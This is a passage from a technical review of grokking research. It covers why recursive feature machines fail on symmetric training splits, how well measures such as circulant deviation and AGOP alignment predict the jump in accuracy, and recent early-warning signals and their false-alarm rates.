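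With such a matrix, the similarity of the test cell (a, a) to a training cell depends only on whether the training cell contains a, and is higher if it does. None of the training cells that contain a has the correct answer 2a, because a + b = 2a only if b = a. Every wrong answer occurs in exactly two of them, once in row a and once in column a. Ridgeless regression multiplies the resulting differences between answers by a positive factor, which cannot reverse them, so the correct answer gets the lowest score in every round. The same obstacle exists in the first round on ordinary data, but here no later round can remove it. Renaming b extends the proof to the other wrapped diagonals.

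The proof doesn't cover every failure that Tomàs and colleagues found. If the held-out set is a single cell, or a diagonal plus some mirrored cells, fewer renamings preserve the training set and the blocks may have more structure. Symmetry still restricts the matrix, but it isn't enough on its own to force the wrong answer. The proof also doesn't cover multiplication, because its cycle has the composite length p − 1.

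### The claim that features determine everything

Mallinar and colleagues write that the jump comes entirely from feature learning, "independently of other aspects of modeling and training". The results from symmetric training sets are hard to reconcile with the second half of that claim. Moving one cell out of the training set raised accuracy from 0% to 98%, even though the kernel, the update rule and the starting matrix were unchanged.

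The training set affects test accuracy mostly through the features. An RFM that fails has a single-stripe matrix, an RFM that succeeds has a richer one, and the orbit test shows that the matrix can predict the answers cell by cell. But this makes feature learning an intermediate step rather than a complete explanation, because an RFM on a symmetric training set also relearns its features in every round and never generalizes. A theory of the jump has to predict which features the RFM will learn, and that depends on the missing cells and the starting matrix.

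Tomàs and colleagues also overstate their result when they say in their discussion that data symmetry alone is enough to explain and predict how these kernels generalize. Their experiments with other starting features contradict this, and a few lines later they write that invariance of the training set is "not the full picture". They acknowledge that different kernels, settings or models may behave differently on the same split.

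Tomàs and colleagues also limit their claims to Abelian groups, in which the order of the two inputs doesn't affect the result. Their evidence covers only cyclic groups, which are equivalent to addition modulo some number. Besides modular arithmetic, they report results for the product groups C₅ × C₁₁ and C₃ × C₇. Since 5 and 11 have no common factor, and neither do 3 and 7, these groups are addition modulo 55 and modulo 21 with the elements relabeled, and the relabeling doesn't affect an RFM with one-hot inputs. A group that isn't cyclic, such as C₅ × C₅, would be a real extension. Most datasets differ even more from the groups tested, because two examples with the same label usually have no exact symmetry connecting them. Tomàs and colleagues give handwritten digits as an example.

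### Whether networks fail on the same splits

No one appears to have trained a neural network on the complete table minus the cells (a, a), the split on which the RFM fails most clearly. Several similar experiments suggest that networks fail for a different reason than the RFM does.

The nearest match is in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), by Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues. They trained a two-block transformer on half the addition table modulo 97, without weight decay. The model grokked when they split the table at random. When they instead always put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same set, either training or test, test accuracy stayed low through 150,000 epochs in all ten runs, which had different seeds and splits.

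That looks like the RFM's failure, but Tian and colleagues explain it by a shortage of information. If the network can learn that order doesn't matter, then (b, a) adds little once it has seen (a, b). They therefore measured coverage, the share of unordered pairs with at least one member in the training set. A random half of the table covers about 75% of the pairs, while the symmetric half covers only 50%, about as many as a random 30% of the table. The network failed to grok fully with a random 40% of the table, which covers 64%, and succeeded with 45%, which covers 70%. When they relaxed the symmetric split, it failed with 70% of mirrored pairs kept together, which covers 65%, and succeeded with 60% kept together, which they say covers 68%, although counting the pairs directly gives about 70%.

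The two thresholds agree well, which supports the coverage explanation. That explanation also points to a difference between the network and the RFM. A table without its main diagonal covers about 97% of the unordered pairs modulo 61, so a network should have no difficulty with it, but the RFM scores 0%.

Networks can also generalize without training on mirror images if they have enough data. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, removed the symmetry from addition modulo 53 by keeping only one of (a, b) and (b, a). Their two-layer network reached at most 85% test accuracy when trained on half of the cells that were left, about a quarter of the full table, but it generalized when trained on 80% of the remaining cells.

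Before it groks, a network may not have learned even that a + b equals b + a. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) compared a network's answers to a + b and b + a for its training examples. Under standard training, the answers did not consistently agree until the network grokked. Penalizing the difference between the two sets of scores made the network generalize sooner. An RFM that starts with this symmetry built into its features does worse than one that starts from the identity matrix, so the symmetry seems to help the network but hinder the RFM. The comparison is loose, though, because the penalty encourages agreement while still letting the network learn other structure.

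The best evidence that a network can still learn good features from a symmetric split comes from an experiment by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan. They trained on the cells (a, b) for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo 101, which holds out every cell (a, a). This split is also symmetric under swapping a and b, although they don't discuss that. Since 10² = 100 = −1 modulo 101, the negative of a square is also a square, so (a, b) and (b, a) are either both in the training set or both held out.

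Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and random initial weights. By update 40,000, the hidden features were good enough that an output layer refitted to the training cells was right on every held-out cell, including the main diagonal, in all 20 runs at their two main settings. This was not ordinary grokking, because the networks' own output layers had reached only 25 to 47% on the held-out cells and still got a few training cells wrong. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that a network can reach 100% on this kind of split without refitting, if it is wide enough and starts from specially constructed weights.

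Random initial weights are a likely reason for the difference. The identity matrix has every symmetry of the table, so an RFM that starts from it can break a symmetry only if the training set does. A network's initial weights already break all of these symmetries. In this respect a network resembles an RFM that starts from features other than the identity, and some of those RFMs do escape the failure. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding a little random noise to the identity before the first round and training the RFM on the table without its main diagonal. If accuracy rises well above zero, the failure depends on an exactly symmetric start, and networks should rarely encounter it. If accuracy stays at zero, the AGOP update must be moving the features back towards a single reflection.

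## How well measures of feature structure predict the jump

An RFM trained on a symmetric split relearns its features in every round but never generalizes, so a change in the features does not by itself mean that a jump is coming. Mallinar and colleagues propose two measures of feature structure, circulant deviation and AGOP alignment, that improve while test accuracy is still near zero. A measure can predict the jump by moving before accuracy does, by forecasting when the jump will come, or by forecasting whether a run will generalize at all. Moving before accuracy does is not enough to forecast whether a run will generalize, because the number of completed rounds also rises before every jump, and it rises the same way in runs that never generalize.

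### Whether the jump is a mirage

Measures of features are only needed if ordinary measures of performance give no warning. In their "mirage" argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim that a graded measure of performance often would give warning. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its digits are right, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 95%. When the chance per digit reaches 70%, the chance of a fully correct answer is still below 3%, but it climbs to 60% by the end. The jump comes from the scoring rule, and a plot of accuracy per digit would show steady progress.

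In modular arithmetic, the model's prediction is the answer with the highest score, and this rule could hide progress. If the score for the correct answer rose steadily from 0 to 1, accuracy would stay at zero until that score overtook all the others. The squared error on the correct score, (1 − s)² for a score s, would fall from the first round, and fastest while s was near 0. But in an RFM, neither the total test loss nor the loss on the correct score moved for about eight rounds. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that sudden transitions like this one are not generally a mirage.

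This reply works for the two losses, but other graded measures of the outputs might still show progress. One is the rank of the correct answer among the 61 scores, which starts well down the list and could climb a long way through score changes too small to affect the squared error. If the rank improved steadily during the flat stretch, the outputs would contain a warning of the jump. Plotting the rank would take a few lines of code.

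Mallinar and colleagues also trained Gaussian RFMs on addition modulo 97 with a range of training fractions, running each for 30 rounds, by which time loss and accuracy had stopped changing. Final test accuracy rose sharply at a training fraction of about 25%, or roughly 2,350 of the 9,409 cells in the addition table, while final test loss fell gradually as the fraction grew. They accept that emergence with more data may be a mirage in Schaeffer's sense, an effect of the chosen metric, even though emergence with more rounds is not. They make no claim about model size, since a kernel machine corresponds to a network of infinite width.

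The same sweep shows that, with this kernel and modulus, an RFM generalizes when a random training set covers well over 25% of the table and fails to when it covers well under 25%. Counting the cells in the training set is therefore enough to predict the outcome in most cases before the first round. A measure of features can improve on this prediction only near the threshold, or when the training set is not random.

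### Circulant deviation

Circulant deviation measures how far an off-diagonal block C of the feature matrix is from being circulant. The measure takes each wrapped diagonal, adds up the squared differences between its entries and their mean, and divides the total for all the diagonals by the squared size of the block:

$$\mathcal D(C) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\big(C_{ij}-m_{j-i}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2},$$

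where $m_d$ is the mean of the entries whose column number minus row number is d, modulo p. Take this block:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\3&1&2\\2&3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The main diagonal has entries 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, so the squared differences from the mean are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. The other two wrapped diagonals are constant, with entries 2, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3, so they contribute nothing. The squares of all nine entries sum to 57, so the deviation is 6/57, or about 0.105. Changing the 4 to a 1 would make the block circulant and the deviation 0.

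The formula in the paper shifts each row to the right by its row number and then measures the variation within each column. This lines up the wrapped anti-diagonals, so it fits the Hankel form. Shifting the rows to the left instead lines up the wrapped diagonals, which fits the circulant form. The block above happens to give 6/57 either way, but the exact circulant with rows 1 2 3, 3 1 2 and 2 3 1 scores 0 with the left shift and 6/42, or 0.143, with the right shift. Mallinar and colleagues report deviations close to 0 at the end of training, so their code presumably uses whichever direction fits the task.

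A block can have a low deviation without having stripes. At p = 61, the expected deviation is about 0.98 if the entries are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, but only about 0.25 if they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The second figure is lower because the entries' common mean adds to the squared size in the denominator but not to the variation in the numerator. A block's deviation can therefore fall just because its average entry gets larger.

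### AGOP alignment

AGOP alignment requires no knowledge of circulant matrices. It compares the AGOP in round t, written $G_t$, with the AGOP at the end of the same run, $G_{\text{end}}$, by treating each matrix as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity:

$$\rho(G_t,G_{\text{end}}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(G_t)_{ij}\,(G_{\text{end}})_{ij}}{\|G_t\|\,\|G_{\text{end}}\|}.$$

The similarity equals 1 when the two matrices are proportional. An earlier study of neural networks by Zhu and colleagues used the same similarity but compared each AGOP with the AGOP of the true target function. This comparison is impossible here because the table defines the target only at one-hot inputs, and many functions with different derivatives match the table at those inputs.

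Alignment doesn't start from zero either. An AGOP has no negative eigenvalues, so the similarity between two of them is never negative, and a strong diagonal in both can make it large. Suppose the final matrix has equal diagonal entries, and the squares of its off-diagonal entries have the same sum as the squares of its diagonal entries. The identity matrix, which contains nothing learned from the data, would then have an alignment of 0.71 with it. The rise in alignment during training is therefore more informative than its level.

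### What the curves show

In the quadratic RFM modulo 61, circulant deviation fell almost linearly and alignment rose gradually for about ten rounds while the test loss barely moved. In the networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained, the measures also improved for 5 to 10 epochs before the test loss did, except that circulant deviation improved late for addition and subtraction.

That difference between the operations is odd, because multiplication is essentially addition with the numbers renamed, and nothing about a network with one-hot inputs and independent random weights favors one set of names over the other. The late improvement may come from the random seeds, or from the cells that contain a zero, which behave differently in multiplication. Repeating the runs with many seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

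With that exception, the measures change before accuracy does. This supports the claim that features improve while accuracy is flat, which is the claim Mallinar and colleagues wanted the measures to support. Predicting when the jump will come would require something more, such as a level of deviation at which accuracy rises sharply, and they do not propose one.

### What the measures need to know in advance

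Alignment cannot forecast the jump because nobody can compute it until the run is over. The final AGOP of another run is a poor substitute, since the circulant blocks differ from one training set to the next, and even two versions of the RFM trained on the same split learned different ones. Alignment also reaches 1 at the end of every run by definition, so the curve will rise even for an RFM whose features settle on something useless.

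Circulant deviation can be computed during the run, but only by someone who already knows what the solution looks like. For multiplication, it also requires reordering by the discrete logarithm. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They call the two measures "a posteriori", and in their conference slides they contrast them with the "a priori" measures, loss and accuracy. They add that in other domains there may be no known number theory that reveals the pattern.

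Even with that knowledge, circulant deviation does not show whether a run will generalize. It is undefined at the start, because the off-diagonal block of the identity matrix is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. On a symmetric split, it can be perfect while test accuracy stays at 0%. For example, an RFM trained on the addition table without the cells (a, a) learns a single-stripe block that is exactly circulant, so its deviation is 0 from the first AGOP onward, apart from rounding error. This is an inference from the form of the matrix rather than a published measurement, but the matrices Tomàs and colleagues plot for such splits agree with it.

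Mallinar and colleagues exclude the identity and the constant matrix when they describe the circulant blocks that an RFM learns, calling them degenerate, but their formula for the deviation does not exclude them. A second number could do so. Let $g_d$ be the mean of wrapped diagonal d minus the mean of the whole block, and compute

$$N = \frac{\big(\sum_d g_d^2\big)^2}{\sum_d g_d^4}.$$

N is roughly the number of diagonals that stand out from the average. At p = 61, it is about 1 for a block with a single stripe and about 34 for a random circulant with entries between 0 and 1. Low deviation together with a large N would be better evidence of useful features than low deviation alone, though the experimenter would still have to know to look for stripes.

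### Measures based on Fourier structure

The three earlier progress measures that Mallinar and colleagues discuss have the same limitation, because the experimenter has to know that Fourier analysis is the right tool. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to track how unevenly a network's weights are spread over the Fourier frequencies. Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio, which is also high when most of the weight is on a few frequencies. Both measures rose before test loss and accuracy improved on modular arithmetic. Barak and colleagues, who studied sparse parity, considered a gap between Fourier coefficients that separates the relevant input bits from the irrelevant ones.

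Circulant deviation turns out to be a Fourier measure as well. Since the Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix, the transformed block $\hat C = \bar F^\top C F$ is diagonal exactly when C is circulant. The transform preserves squared size, and averaging C along its wrapped diagonals is the same as deleting the off-diagonal entries of $\hat C$. Therefore

$$\mathcal D(C) = \frac{\sum_{j\neq k}|\hat C_{jk}|^2}{\sum_{j,k}|\hat C_{jk}|^2}.$$

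Circulant deviation is the share of the block that links a wave in a to a wave of a different frequency in b. It is zero when each frequency is paired only with itself, however many frequencies there are. The Gini coefficient and the inverse participation ratio rise when the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. A random circulant block contains all the frequencies, so its deviation is zero even though its weights are not concentrated. Circulant deviation is therefore the better choice for an RFM, while the concentration measures are better suited to networks whose units each settle on one frequency.

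### Signals that need no finished model

Several papers from 2026 propose signals that an experimenter can compute during training without knowing the solution. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how well a network's last hidden layer separates the possible answers. The signal is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes, divided by the average squared distance of examples from the centre of their own class. The alarm threshold is 2.5 times this ratio's value at step 3,000. In all eight transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio reached the threshold before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with a lead of 950 ± 250 steps. The drop in weight norm that Golwala used for comparison came about 450 steps after accuracy had passed 95%.

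Lead time alone is weak evidence that an alarm predicts the jump. These eight networks reached 95% at step 5,100 on average, so an alarm that went off at step 3,100 in every run would have had an average lead of 2,000 steps. A better test is whether the alarm improves a forecast of when the jump happens, and in these runs it does. Predicting the jump 950 steps after the alarm gives a typical error of 250 steps, while always predicting step 5,100 gives about 470. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy because it fits and tests the rule on the same eight runs.

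The lead also changes with the task. In single runs it was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for composing permutations of five objects, so the figure of 950 doesn't apply to other tasks. In the permutation run the weight norm gave a warning too, 12,600 steps ahead, although it had lagged in every run on modular arithmetic. The ratio also requires labelled held-out examples, as test accuracy does. All eight repeated runs grokked, so they don't show how often the alarm would go off in a run that never groks.

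*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a measure called the commutator defect, which needs only training data. To compute it, one takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting point, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths. It is zero if the order makes no difference and large if the loss surface is strongly curved. The defect counts as a warning of grokking when it exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor.

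In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found that the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before the jump. The newer experiments use two tasks: SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before the jump in all 15 bracket runs that grokked. Xu reports 11 out of 11 for SCAN, but the detection rate was 11 out of 12 because another run grokked without a detectable alarm beforehand. These counts include only runs that grokked, so they don't measure how often the alarm is false.

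Xu also fits a formula for the lead on SCAN, $\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$, where $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network groks. It fits the 11 runs closely (R² = 0.990), and in principle one could solve it for $t_{\text{grok}}$ as soon as the alarm goes off. The formula describes the trend over the faster runs but is not suitable for predicting when a slow run will grok. Because the exponent is above 1, the predicted lead grows faster than $t_{\text{grok}}$ and eventually exceeds it, which is impossible. For grokking at step 115,000, about the slowest in the sweep, the formula gives a lead of roughly 140,000 steps.

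### False alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms for their signal, which they compute from the probabilities that a two-layer transformer gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples. At each step, they summarize the logarithms of these probabilities by 19 quantiles. They then fit a linear model to how the quantiles move over a short window and measure how badly it reconstructs that window. A large error means that the outputs are changing irregularly.

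They tested the signal on 17 new runs of modular addition, 5 of which grokked. The results depend on how far the error must rise above the run's own baseline:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

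Under the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues had chosen in advance, 4 of the 10 alarms were correct. An alarm raised the chance that a run would grok from 29% to 40%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the median lead is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs and raised no false alarms. When they halved the learning rate in response to the signal, training did not reliably speed up, and one run in ten failed.

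The runs in this experiment differed in weight decay, which strongly affects whether a network groks, so the weight decay setting alone might have predicted the outcome as well as the new signal did. On a pool of 22 runs, the total weight norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the largest value of the new signal scored 0.41. The norm was much worse at predicting when a run would grok. With thresholds meant to give both measures the same false-alarm rate, the norm gave advance warning of none of the grokking runs, while the new signal gave advance warning of three quarters of them.

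Wang and colleagues also considered the AGOP as a competing signal, but they had enough saved checkpoints to compute it for only one run, so they could not compare it fairly.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses stricter scoring and many more runs. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event that still trigger an alarm. Howe sets thresholds using only training runs, with false alarms capped at 5%. For networks that grok on handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay. That lead collapsed when Howe held the weight norm at values where ordinary runs never generalize.

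For networks trained on modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap. Some unsuccessful runs had developed the relevant structure but could not generalize, and they showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. Another, label-free signal at first seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. It failed a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, because it was mostly detecting Howe's interventions in training.

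Howe then studied induction heads in small language models. These are parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. An attention head that attends to the previous token forms earlier, so Howe used its appearance as the alarm. Over 30 runs with identical settings, the order of the alarms matched the order in which induction heads formed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but had a lead of only 50 steps, so it detected the change while it was happening. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not form induction heads.

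This work has a single author, who registered the predictions only in the project's own repository. Howe's claim that earlier work never scored lead times against false alarms is also overstated, since Wang and colleagues had done so. But the failures show that structure that normally accompanies generalization can be present in a run that will never generalize. This pattern is convincing because the symmetric splits show the same thing in an RFM.

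### A fair forecasting test

RFMs would suit this kind of test because each run takes little compute and, once the task, kernel and starting matrix are fixed, the outcome depends only on the training cells. An experimenter could train hundreds of RFMs on random training sets with fractions above and below the 25% threshold, so that many runs succeed and many fail. The failures should include symmetric splits, because these are the hardest cases for circulant deviation and a low false-alarm rate would mean little without them.

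A forecast of the jump may use only data from rounds that have already happened. This rules out AGOP alignment as Mallinar and colleagues define it, since it requires the final matrix, but allows the similarity between the AGOPs of two successive rounds, which requires neither that matrix nor a known pattern. The experimenter can include circulant deviation if they state that it relies on knowing the solution. They should choose every threshold on one group of runs, then test it once, unchanged, on new runs with a different modulus.

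Each forecast also has to be more accurate than simple baselines. For whether a run will generalize, the baselines are the training fraction and a check for symmetry. For when the jump will come, they are the average round of the jump in earlier runs and, as a check on the mirage argument, the rank of the correct answer. In networks, training settings such as the learning rate and weight decay are also a strong baseline. Xu and colleagues use such settings to bound the delay in ridge regression before training begins, and forecasts from the norm-based delay law for networks were off by about 35% on average. An RFM has no learning rate or weight decay, so any forecast has to come from the data, the kernel or the features.

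The results should include the lead time, the false-alarm rate and the error in the predicted round together. Since the jump comes after about eight to ten rounds, a useful forecast would have to come by about round five and be accurate to within a round or two. Circulant deviation might well achieve this on random training sets but also falsely predict a jump on every symmetric one. It would then predict when an RFM generalizes but not whether it does.
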